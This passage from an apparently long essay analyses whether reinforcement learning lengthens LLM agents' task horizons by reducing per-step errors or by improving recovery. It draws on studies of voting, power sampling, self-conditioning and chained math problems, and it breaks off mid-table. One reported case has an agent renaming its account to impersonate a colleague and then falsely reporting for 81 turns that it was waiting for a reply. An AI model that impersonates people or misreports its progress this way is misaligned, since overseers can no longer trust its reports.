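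$$0.9^5 + 5(0.9)^4(0.1) + 10(0.9)^3(0.1)^2 \approx 0.991.$$

If a model makes independent slips on 10% of steps, a majority vote over five answers at each step raises the 50% horizon from about 7 steps to about 81. If the errors instead come from missing skills, all five answers are wrong whenever one is, so voting changes nothing. The table gives the horizon for both cases and for a mixture, using figures calculated for this example.

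| Source of the errors | One answer per step | Majority of five | Unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips at 10% of steps | 7 steps | 81 steps | no limit |
| 2% of steps missing, slips at 8% of the rest | 7 steps | 28 steps | 34 steps |
| 10% of steps missing | 7 steps | 7 steps | 7 steps |

A small share of missing skills soon becomes the main obstacle. In the mixed case, missing skills cause only about a fifth of the original errors, but they keep the horizon at 34 steps no matter how many votes the agent takes.

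A model can sometimes do a step but usually get it wrong, which is neither a slip nor a missing skill. If it gets the step right 40% of the time and its wrong answers agree with each other, a majority vote over five attempts is right only 32% of the time, so voting makes things worse. RL could still help by reinforcing the attempts that succeed. When voting fixes a step, that is therefore good evidence that the model already had the ability, but the model may also have the ability when voting fails.

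### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to take a language model through more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests that they cite, leading models had to write out the whole solution. The models did well with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves), but with more disks, their success fell to zero.

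Meyerson and colleagues made a fresh call to the model for every move. The prompt contained the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one of them had k more votes than any other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

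$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}}.$$

The reported error rates were roughly one in a thousand per answer. At exactly that rate, a model without voting would make about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With voting at k = 3, the formula implies an error rate of about one in a billion per move and a 99.9% chance of finishing without a mistake.

The lead the system needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the same formula, a model that slips at 10% of steps would need a lead of eight votes for a 95% chance of completing the puzzle. That would take about ten answers per move if the errors were independent. But the system has to vote on single steps. If the same model voted on blocks of 200 steps, it would need more than a billion times as much computation, because it would almost never produce a correct block, just as it would almost never complete a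 whole task in one sample.

The model was OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length before it answers. Meyerson and colleagues chose it because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models they tested, and they estimated it would save thousands of dollars compared with the others. The system discarded answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. With k = 3, the system needed more than three million answers and got every move right.

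A preliminary check also showed that nearly all of the errors were slips. The researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. At an error rate of one in a thousand, each run would contain about ten errors. If the errors had come from missing skills, the same steps would have failed in both runs.

Some steps were much harder than others, however. One move needed 18 votes because the model often misread which disk was on top of a peg. When the researchers included long or badly formatted answers from the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding the long or badly formatted answers removed some of these shared errors.

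This is a striking result about execution, but it is weak evidence for premise 1. The prompt supplied the plan, in which every move either shifts the smallest disk one peg clockwise or is the only legal move that leaves that disk in place. With only two kinds of step, the experiment was very unlikely to reveal a missing skill. It also used a finished commercial model rather than a base model, so it shows what voting can add without further RL, but not what pretraining alone provides.

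Debugging is also harder to divide up than the puzzle. Three short lists fully describe the puzzle's state, whereas an agent fixing a bug would have to pass on everything relevant it had learned. Votes are also harder to count, since two correct patches rarely match character for character. Meyerson and colleagues tried a version in which the model divided the problem up itself and voted on both the divisions and the answers. It solved every five-digit multiplication and 95% of six-digit ones. This partly answers the objection about the plan, but multiplication is unusually easy to divide.

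### Better answers from the same base model

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) provides more direct evidence about pretraining. Karan and Du asked whether a different way of sampling answers from a model could match RL without any training or reward. Two of their three models were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of it specialized in mathematics. The third, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was instruction-tuned.

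The method aims to sample each complete answer x in proportion to p(x)⁴, where p(x) is the probability the model gives that answer. This favors answers that are likely as a whole. Low-temperature sampling, a common alternative, sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately, so it can favor different answers. Suppose one answer starts with token A and has a probability of 40%, while two others start with token B and have 30% each. Sharpening the first token to the fourth power selects B about 84% of the time, because B has more total probability. Sharpening whole answers selects A about 61% of the time, because A leads to the single most likely answer.

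No one can calculate p(x)⁴ for every possible answer, so Karan and Du approximate it with a standard statistical method, Metropolis–Hastings sampling. The algorithm writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far, and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the model is to generate each version, and never checks whether an answer is correct. After ten such rewrites, it adds the next block.

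The comparison was with GRPO training on a standard set of competition mathematics problems. Models had one attempt at each problem in MATH500 (500 competition problems), HumanEval (164 short programming problems) and GPQA (198 graduate-level science questions). The figures are percentages.

| Model | Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
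| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | RL (GRPO) | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | RL (GRPO) | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
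| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | RL (GRPO) | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH500, the test closest to the RL training data, power sampling gave the two Qwen models about 86% of the improvement that RL gave them. Low temperature alone gave 54% of that improvement for the general model and 67% for the math model. Many of the errors that RL removed were therefore slips, which could also be avoided by no longer sampling tokens to which the base model gave low probability.

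Karan and Du describe their results on mathematics as on par with RL, which is slightly generous, since RL was ahead by more than three points for both Qwen models. Their method's largest advantage over RL, nearly 60 points on HumanEval, came from the Phi model, whose score had fallen after RL. That advantage reflects a poor training run more than hidden ability, and sampling at low temperature had already raised the same model's score to 58.5%.

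Similar scores also don't prove that RL and power sampling solve the same problems. But Karan and Du found that the RL-trained model's answers were concentrated among those to which the base model already assigned high probability, as we would expect if RL mostly makes likely answers more likely.

These results may not carry over to long tasks. The answers on MATH500 averaged 679 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. At the average length, power sampling generated 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Under Karan and Du's formula, that multiple grows in proportion to answer length, so a run of 100,000 tokens would require about 1,300 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. An agent would also have to undo its actions whenever the algorithm rewrote an earlier part of the run. The experiment supports premise 1 for short problems in mathematics and code, but a 200-step repair may include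 kinds of step that these problems never require.

### Step-by-step tests on agent tasks

Base models are awkward to test on agent tasks because they have had no training in following long instructions or working over many turns. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by cutting successful runs off partway and asking the base model only for what comes next. For bug fixing, 241 questions ask for the next command and 243 ask the model to choose the next plan from several options. Another 1,575 involve finding the faulty code, choosing the right patch or choosing a good test. A further 1,084 questions ask for the next command when installing the software a research project needs.

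These are steps of intermediate size, taken from correct states and given to base models, which is almost exactly what premise 1 requires. The scoring is less suitable. Recognizing a correct patch among several is easier than writing one, so the multiple-choice questions may overstate ability. The command questions are scored by exact match, so a different command is marked wrong even if it would have worked. An average score is also ambiguous in the same way as a success curve. If a base model gets 80% of next commands right, it may slip on one in five attempts at every command, or it may be unable to produce one in five of the commands. Asking each question several times would show which is happening.

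Prompting also makes it hard to tell whether a base model can do a step. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a developer's report on a new base model, notes that the quality and length of the worked examples in a prompt can substantially change base models' scores on reasoning tests. It adds that base models often make formatting errors and that their results vary widely between samples. A base model that fails a step under one prompt may succeed under another, so its measured accuracy is better treated as a lower bound on its ability.

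Zhu and colleagues did repeat each step. They took equal numbers of intermediate states from runs before and after RL, and sampled 16 actions from each model in every state. One task was FrozenLake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into holes, which is simple enough to calculate the exact value of every move. The other was programming over several turns, where they scored the code at each turn by the share of unit tests it passed.

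The RL-trained model chose better actions than the earlier model on only 42.8% of the FrozenLake states and 46.8% of the programming states. The average quality of its actions was no higher, although it succeeded more often over complete runs. Its advantage at single steps appeared mainly after errors, so it counts as recovery rather than a lower per-step error as defined here. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) also found a small difference between single steps taken from shared states, in games where an agent gathers evidence before answering. On one group of games, a step by the RL-trained agent raised the probability of the correct answer by only 0.9% more than a step by the untrained one.

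This is good evidence that RL can improve whole runs without making the typical step better. It supports premise 1 less firmly, because these are averages over many states. If RL taught the model a kind of step it had never managed, and that step came up in 3% of states, the averages would hardly change, but many runs that used to fail would succeed. A more direct measure would be the share of states in which all 16 of the earlier model's actions were bad and most of the later model's were good. The starting model also appears to have been the post-trained release of Qwen3-4B, not its base model, and the programming runs had at most ten turns.

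Failures on longer software tasks often look like near misses. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed runs from a model before its RL training. The runs were on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks on which the model's median run took 150 steps. In 84% of the failures, the model had broken nothing that worked before. The median failed run passed 86% of the tests for the new behavior, and 59% passed at least 80%.

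A model that fails only a few of a task's tests may have slipped, or those tests may require the hardest step, which it cannot do. In the second case, it would fail the same tests every time. Running the failed tasks again and recording whether the same tests fail would separate slips from missing skills, even if no run passed every test.

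## What does reinforcement learning change in a long run?

According to premise 2, RL makes a model go wrong at fewer steps and repair more of its mistakes. The earlier horizon formula covers only the error rate, but one more quantity extends it to repairs. Suppose an agent errs at each step with probability e and repairs a share c of its errors before they ruin the task. The chance that a step produces a fatal error is then

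$$e_{\text{fatal}} = e(1-c),$$

and the 50% horizon is about 0.69 divided by this number. The rates in the table are invented.

| Agent | Error per step | Share repaired | Fatal error per step | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs nothing | 2% | 0% | 2% | 34 steps |
| Repairs half | 2% | 50% | 1% | 69 steps |
| Repairs nine in ten | 2% | 90% | 0.2% | 346 steps |
| Makes a tenth as many errors | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 346 steps |

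An agent that repairs 90% of its errors succeeds as often, at every task length, as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Final success rates therefore cannot show whether RL lowered the error rate or improved recovery. Researchers have to test these separately, by starting the agent from a correct state and counting its errors, then starting it from a state that contains a mistake and checking whether it recovers.

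The two agents would also perform differently if steps were scarce, because repairs use up steps. If each repair takes five extra steps, the agent with the 2% error rate spends only about 27 extra steps on a 300-step bug. But on tasks where most first attempts are wrong, repairs take up much of the run, and a tight limit on steps would remove most of the benefit of being good at them.

### Why imitation leaves recovery weak

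Pretraining teaches a model to imitate human-written text. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analyzed how imitation can affect performance on long tasks in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. They considered a learner that copies an expert's decisions, such as a program that learns to steer a car from recordings of a human driver. The learner chooses wrongly with probability ε in situations the expert meets. The task has T steps, and the penalty for a wrong step is at most 1.

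If the learner always returned to familiar situations after a mistake, the expected cost would be about εT. But a small steering error can take the car to the edge of the road, where the human never drove, and the recordings contain no example of how to get back. In the worst case, every later step is wrong as well. A first mistake at step t then costs T − t + 1, and adding up the possible first mistakes gives at most

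$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon\,(T-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2},$$

which grows with the square of the task length. Ross and Bagnell's theorem states the bound as εT².

With ε at 1%, a learner that recovers immediately from each error makes on average 0.1 wrong steps in a ten-step task and 1 in a hundred-step task. A learner that never recovers makes about 0.5 and 37. Making the task ten times longer therefore multiplies the wrong steps by ten for the learner that recovers and by about 70 for the one that doesn't.

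The theorem gives the worst-case number of wrong steps, not of failed tasks. If a single error ruins the task, the learner's later steps don't affect the outcome. The result matters for tasks where errors can be repaired, because the learner is least informed about what to do after an error, when it needs to make the repair.

A year later, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and those answers are added to the training data. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, the total error grows only in proportion to the task length. For long agent runs, people would have to correct a very large number of transcripts.

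RL uses a reward in place of an expert. Suppose a model tries to fix a bug 16 times and breaks a working function in ten of those attempts. In three of the ten, it reads the test output, restores the function and passes the tests. These three attempts get the reward, and training makes their repairs more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* traces this idea to Ranzato and colleagues, who proposed RL for language models in 2015 to address exposure bias, the same problem at the level of tokens.

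However, training can reinforce recovery only if the model already recovers from its mistakes sometimes. Pretraining provides some examples of recovery, since people post broken code online along with the fix. But those are other people's mistakes, and a model may make different ones.

### A task with nothing to plan

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues tested how long models can carry out a plan they are given. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the result. If the first two words are "alarm" (−31) and "coach" (88), the correct totals are −31 and 57. Because the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the words), the task tests only execution.

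The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, each on 100 sequences. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn, but even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its sequences within 15 turns.

The total starts at zero, so the first answer is just the number in the dictionary, and the model adds nothing until the second turn. This makes the contrast a little less striking. However, the researchers also tested the parts separately. Models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, turn after turn. Accuracy declined slowly when they were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and much faster when they also had to look the numbers up.

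Larger models lasted considerably longer, even though they had no advantage in knowledge or planning. The gains from size showed no sign of shrinking, but the researchers did not fit a scaling law because they had at most four sizes per family. Growth in horizon may therefore not all come from RL, since a larger model can have a longer horizon before RL begins.

### Errors that lead to more errors

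Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, so the error per step was not constant. The model might do worse as the transcript grows, regardless of what it contains, or it might do worse because the transcript contains mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further as the researchers planted more errors. They call this second effect self-conditioning. Pretraining teaches a model to predict likely text, and after a transcript full of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely.

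Larger models handled long transcripts better, but not errors planted in them. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose.

However, self-conditioning cannot explain why the horizons are under 15 turns. The researchers count a sequence as failed at its first mistake, and until then the context contains no mistakes for the model to react to. To fail half of its sequences within 15 turns, a model must make an error in at least 4.5% of turns on average, with no earlier mistakes in its context. That is the per-step error as defined here, and it must come from long transcripts or from having to track a total.

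Self-conditioning harms an agent in tasks that allow repair, where it lowers c, the share of errors the agent repairs. Suppose, again with invented rates, that after an error an agent has a 30% chance at each step of repairing it and a 10% chance of making it fatal. The agent then repairs 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 75%, of its errors. If having the error in its context makes further mistakes more likely and raises the chance of a fatal one to 30%, it repairs only half. The fatal error rate doubles and the horizon halves, even though the agent is as accurate as before when its context contains no errors.

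### Why thinking models resist

"Thinking" models write out long reasoning before each answer, and developers usually use RL to train them to do this. With thinking on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 did not change with the number of errors the researchers planted in the earlier answers, even when all of those answers were wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. RL may make a model aim to succeed at the task rather than produce the most likely continuation. Or the format may be responsible, because the chat system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each new turn independently. In the traces they inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

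The evidence favors the format as at least part of the answer. Thinking is a setting on these Qwen3 models, and the same trained network resists planted errors only when it is on, so RL cannot have removed the tendency from the network altogether. Showing a Gemma3 model only the most recent turns also reduced self-conditioning, without any training. This works for a running total, where the model needs only the last answer, but programming requires remembering more than the last few commands.

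Gemma3 models prompted to reason step by step still got worse with planted errors, though in that test their earlier reasoning, including any errors, stayed in the context. RL may well have taught the Qwen3 models to reason afresh each turn. Showing this would require comparing a model before and after RL with the same history in its context.

Prompting models to check their work and taking a majority vote on each turn, which need no further training, both helped little. When prompted to check their previous total before continuing, the Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of context because checking took so many tokens. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, because they often failed at the checking itself, sometimes through arithmetic mistakes. Majority voting also gave only small gains, although it had succeeded on the Towers of Hanoi, where each vote came from a fresh call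 with a short prompt. In the running-total task, all the votes share one long transcript, so whatever causes one wrong vote can cause others.

Thinking also lets a model take many more steps in a single turn. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers from the dictionary at once. DeepSeek-R1, its RL-trained thinking counterpart, managed more than 100, and GPT-5, the best model in the September 2025 comparison, managed 2,176. But R1 also uses far more tokens on each answer, so comparing it with V3 does not separate the effect of RL from that of the extra computation.

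### Later tests of exact execution

Newer work suggests that some of the early failures depend on how the model keeps track of where it is in the task. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), Pai and Xian had a model carry out MD5, an algorithm that turns a file into a short fingerprint, through 196 tool calls. Each call needs the exact result of earlier ones, and one incorrect bit makes the fingerprint wrong. Pai and Xian present their result as a reply to pessimism about compounding errors. The model had more help than in the running-total task, though, because it carried its state explicitly and the system repeated each basic operation to make the arithmetic reliable.

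*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which measures the chance of failure per step in Qwen3 models of the same sizes, reports that Pai and Xian's model in that experiment sometimes lost track of the round number because the transcript never stated it. A counter that the model wrote out at each step stayed correct. The paper also cites a finding that long inputs reduce accuracy even when the added length is only blank space, which supports the view that transcripts become harder to use as they grow, whatever they contain.

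These results suggest that the 15-turn figure is specific to models that answer immediately and keep no notes, rather than a general limit. They are weaker evidence about how models recover from mistakes, because exact execution leaves few mistakes to recover from.

### Agents that don't notice

Agents often repeat themselves in failed runs on more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that about 20% on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text game) resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that such judgments are subjective. An agent that repeats a failed search ten times may be imitating its own transcript, or it may have nothing better to try.

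*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of work on long tasks, describes a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model falls into a loop in some runs and rarely gets out. These breakdowns aren't clearly related to how full the context window is, so length alone probably doesn't cause them.

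Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for when recovery could have begun. They had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Errors typically first appeared less than a fifth of the way through a run. In 72% of the runs, something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those, no agent acted on it. So about 63% of the failed runs (72% × 88%) contained a warning that no agent acted on.

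One agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. Instead, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues report that no response in any of the runs removed the error's effects. This result doesn't measure how often agents recover, because the sample excluded runs in which the agent recovered and succeeded. But the unused warnings show that the agents had already received all the information they needed for many repairs. They lacked either the habit of checking or the ability to understand the warnings.

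### After a mistake

Zhu and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter model before and after RL. In ordinary states from the middle of a run, the RL-trained model chose no better actions than the starting model. The researchers then repeated the comparison in states that contained a fresh mistake.

In FrozenLake, the researchers made a random move that took the agent further from the goal. In the programming task, they had a smaller model damage the code so that it passed fewer tests. After these errors, the RL-trained model chose the better action in 65.7% of FrozenLake states and 67.3% of programming states. When the runs continued, the RL-trained model reached the goal in FrozenLake 51.3% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the starting model. In programming, the figures were 38.5% and 22.9%.

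Planted mistakes are a weak substitute for real ones, as the researchers acknowledge. A bug inserted by a small model may be easier to spot than one the agent wrote itself, and Ross and Bagnell's problem concerns a learner's own errors. A further test used mistakes the models had made themselves. Zhu and colleagues collected 191 runs from a benchmark of software tool calls, about half from each model, and each run ended in a faulty call. Continuing from those points, the RL-trained model corrected the call in its next action 41.4% of the time and the starting model 27.2%. A difference that large across 191 cases is unlikely to be chance.

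The RL-trained model was also worse than the starting model early in a run and better late. This may be the same finding, because late states are more likely to contain an earlier error. The comparison in ordinary states is also imprecise, because some of those states must already have contained mistakes. If the RL-trained model does better in those, it may be somewhat worse than the starting model in states that contain no mistakes.

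### What happens when turns are scarce

An agent that succeeds by repairing its errors should lose its advantage when it has no time for repairs. Zhu and colleagues tested this by limiting the number of turns and telling the model about the limit. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts. "Mixed limits" is a version of RL described below.

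| Task (full limit) | Quarter of the turns: before RL | Standard RL | Mixed limits | All turns: before RL | Standard RL | Mixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70) | 30.3 | 28.7 | 37.6 | 61.6 | 72.4 | 73.5 |
| Programming (10) | 34.0 | 29.2 | 38.1 | 48.3 | 59.0 | 61.2 |
| Tool calls (24) | 3.0 | 2.5 | 8.5 | 26.4 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| Database queries (10) | 23.1 | 23.1 | 28.9 | 33.5 | 46.0 | 47.5 |

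Standard RL raised success by 4 to 13 percentage points when agents had all their turns, but it didn't help on any of the four tasks when they had only a quarter of them. The short limit makes some FrozenLake and tool-call tasks impossible for any agent, but that cannot explain the result for programming or databases, where an agent can solve the task in one turn if its first submission is correct.

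During training on the programming task, the average reward for whole runs rose by 0.331, on a scale from 0 to 1, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. RL seems to have made ordinary errors slightly worse here.

The recovery formula suggests why. If the limit leaves enough room for repairs, a run with a repaired mistake earns the same reward as a run without mistakes. Lowering e by some amount lowers the fatal error by only 1 − c times that amount, so the same reduction in e lowers the fatal error a tenth as much for an agent that repairs 90% of its errors as for one that repairs none. A 0/1 reward also reinforces everything in a successful run, including any mistakes the model later fixed.

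If this explanation is right, RL should reduce ordinary errors when those errors are more likely to cause failure. Zhu and colleagues tested this by drawing a different turn limit for each task during training, from a tenth of the full limit to all of it. The resulting model did better than the starting model on every task at a quarter of the full limit, matched standard RL at the full limit, and chose better single actions. A model trained on FrozenLake with GiGPO, an RL algorithm that credits individual steps by comparing actions taken from the same state, also chose better single actions. GiGPO had no such effect on programming, where the same state rarely recurs.

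Whether RL lowers the per-step error or improves recovery therefore depends on what the training penalizes, and premise 2 should treat the two as separate effects. The premise still passes the test set earlier, under which it would fail if the horizon grew while both stayed the same. But the standard runs in this study reduced the share of errors that proved fatal, so "RL reduces the error per step" is the wrong description of them.

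The distinction matters little for an agent that can edit a file again and rerun the tests. But an agent that sends payments or deletes records cannot undo its errors, so c is close to zero for those actions, and a horizon measured on software tasks would overstate what the agent can safely do.

### More attempts and more searches

In the search tasks described earlier, Zhai and colleagues also varied how many searches the agent could make in each run. Their full results show how the gain from RL depends on this limit. A comparison question needs two independent searches, while a chained question needs a second search that uses a name found in the first. All figures are percentages.

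| Questions | Searches allowed | One attempt: before RL | After RL | 64 attempts: before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 31.6 | 29.9 | 82 | 85 |
| Comparison | 5 | 18.6 | 27.8 | 82 | 86 |
| Chained | 0 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| Chained | 1 | 30.7 | 27.2 | 67 | 71 |
| Chained | 2 | 34.1 | 32.7 | 76 | 80 |
| Chained | 5 | 36.3 | 33.5 | 77 | 81 |

Zhai and colleagues attribute the gain on chained questions to composition, reasoning that these questions need two searches, with the second depending on the first. The table gives little support for that. With only one search allowed, which rules out chaining, the RL-trained agent was four points ahead of the starting model at 64 attempts, and with no searches it was six points ahead. The starting model also solved 67 of the 100 questions with one search, so most of them did not strictly require two.

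The comparison questions are more informative about long runs. Before RL, the agent did much worse on single attempts with up to five searches than with up to two. It could have stopped after two searches and answered, but apparently it often failed to do so usefully. After RL, the extra searches lowered its score by only two points. RL considerably improved the agent on the long version of the task but not on the short one, as Zhu and colleagues also found.

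In both studies, the RL-trained agent was also ahead of the starting model after many attempts, unlike the models that Yue and colleagues tested on mathematics. Both also found that the starting model was fairly likely to take the same actions as the RL-trained agent. Zhai and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among. The starting model's perplexity was about 2 on the RL-trained agent's search queries and about 3 on its reasoning between searches. The largest change was in how the agent used the results it found.

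The two studies differ on single attempts. Zhu and colleagues' training substantially raised the success rate of single runs. On chained questions, Zhai and colleagues' agent was slightly less likely to succeed on one attempt after RL than before, and more likely to succeed only when given about four or more attempts. Their training was small, with 200 questions and a single 7-billion-parameter model, so the result is weak evidence against Premise 2, even though it looks inconsistent with the greater reliability that premise predicts. Because the training didn't raise success on single attempts, it also can't show how RL does so. Zhu and colleagues' evidence deserves more weight because they tested more tasks, models and algorithms and measured recovery directly.

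In all five chained questions that only the RL-trained agent solved, the starting model's first search found the paragraph with the right name in it. The starting model then asked the first question again in other words, made the second search too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The RL-trained agent copied the name and searched for it. On these questions, RL improved one kind of step from a correct state, not recovery from errors. The starting model may hardly have been able to take that step, since it failed these questions 64 times out of 64. Sampling its second search repeatedly from the same state would show how often it could.

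Zhai and colleagues also trained a copy of the model to imitate error-free worked examples for the same 200 questions. That copy solved 73 of the chained questions, fewer than before training. The RL-trained agent solved nine that the imitator didn't, and the imitator solved one that the RL-trained agent didn't. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. This fits Ross and Bagnell's account, in which a learner that has seen only correct behavior does badly once it makes a mistake. The result also has a simpler explanation: imitation cut the number of different search sequences per question from about 40 to 15, and a model that keeps repeating the same searches gains little from 64 attempts.

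### Did the base model already know how to recover?

If the model could already recover from errors before RL, then improving that ability is elicitation and the argument holds. If RL has to create the ability, longer horizons depend on something that pretraining did not supply.

Before RL, the models in these experiments could sometimes recover from errors. They corrected 27% of faulty tool calls at the next action and still succeeded in 23% of damaged programming runs. They therefore had some ability to recover, but failed too often for the failures to be occasional slips. RL raised both rates by a factor of about 1.5, which looks more like strengthening an ability than creating one.

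Even an increase of that size can lengthen the horizon considerably if the agent has turns to try again, because small gains in recovery compound over tries much as small gains in accuracy do over steps. With only one chance to correct each faulty call, going from 27.2% to 41.4% lowers the fatal error by a fifth and lengthens the horizon by about 24%. If the agent can retry and each try has the same chance of success, the share of errors left after m tries is 0.728ᵐ before RL and 0.586ᵐ after. The horizon then becomes 1.9 times as long with three tries and almost nine times as long with ten.

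That calculation assumes that every error is equally repairable and that a failed repair does no harm. Both assumptions are doubtful. A starting model that corrects 27% of errors may always correct the same quarter or so and never correct the rest, so further tries would not help. Self-conditioning also implies that failed repairs in the transcript make the next attempt less likely to work.

Recovery also combines several abilities: noticing that something is wrong, working out which earlier step caused it, and undoing that step. A base model may be able to do all three but rarely start. The blog post *rl elicits the procedural art of reasoning* takes roughly this view when it describes RL as teaching a model when to backtrack. If this view is right, telling a model to check its work should bring out much of the ability without RL. In the running-total task, this worked only briefly for one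 family of models and hardly at all for the other, partly because the models made mistakes while checking. At least in that task, they lacked some of the ability as well as the habit.

None of this settles what pretraining alone provides, because none of the recovery tests clearly began with a base model. The starting models may have already practiced correcting mistakes in earlier post-training. A stronger test would take a true base model, collect errors from its own runs, and sample many next steps after each error. If the model sometimes repaired nearly every kind of error, RL would only need to make those repairs more frequent. Errors it never repaired would limit c. Once recovery reached that limit, the horizon could grow further only if the model made fewer errors.

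## Does skill at separate steps add up to skill at the whole task?

The formula pⁿ uses the same p for how often a model gets an isolated step right and how often it gets the same kind of step right in the middle of a long task. If these rates differ, better scores on isolated steps may do little to lengthen the tasks a model can complete. The running-total task already gave some reason to suspect that they differ, because models did well on the parts and badly on the whole.

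Researchers can directly test whether skill at separate steps adds up by giving a model chains of short problems. They measure its accuracy on single problems, multiply those accuracies to predict the share of chains it will solve, and compare the prediction with the share it actually solves.

### Two easy problems in a row

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues ran this check in *h1*. They took word problems from GSM8K, a set of school math questions, and chained them so that each answer is an input to the next problem. In one chain, Weng earns $10 by babysitting. Betty wants a wallet that costs ten times that amount. She has half the money and gets $45 from her family, so she still needs $5. That 5 becomes the number of pages in a letter James writes to each of two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model gets the whole chain at once, and only the last answer counts.

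The starting model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (instruction-tuned, not a base model), solved 82.79% of single problems. If errors were independent, it would solve 68.54% of two-problem chains and 56.75% of three-problem chains, but it solved only 35.06% and 20.07%. By the horizon formula, its success rate should have fallen to 50% at a chain length between three and four problems, but it was already well below that at two.

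Differences in difficulty between problems can't explain the shortfall, because when each chain draws its problems at random, the expected success rate is pⁿ whether errors come from slips or missing skills.

Motwani and colleagues therefore add a factor to the formula. If sⱼ is the probability that everything is still correct after problem j, then

$$s_j = p\,\sigma_j\,s_{j-1}, \qquad s_0 = 1.$$

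Here p is the accuracy on single problems, and σⱼ is what they call horizon-dependent reliability. It covers whatever problem j demands because of its place in the chain, such as remembering which earlier result to use. The first problem makes no such demand, so σ₁ is 1. For two problems,

$$\sigma_2 = \frac{0.3506}{0.8279^2} \approx 0.51.$$

After getting the first problem right, the model got the second right only about 42% of the time, although it solved 83% of such problems when they were given alone.

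Applying the equation to the other published accuracies gives factors of 0.69, 0.40 and 0.64 for the third, fourth and fifth problems. Motwani and colleagues suggest that accuracy can collapse because σ declines as chains get longer, but these values show no steady decline. They look more like a large reduction at every link. The product of all four factors, including the one for the second problem, is 0.09, so even a model that solved every problem when given it separately would solve only 9% of five-problem chains if it kept the same factors.

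### What training on chains changes

If the shortfall comes from weakness in a skill that single problems don't exercise, RL on single problems shouldn't remove the shortfall. Motwani and colleagues compared four ways of training the same model, using roughly equal computation for each. The figures are percentages of problems or chains solved.

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
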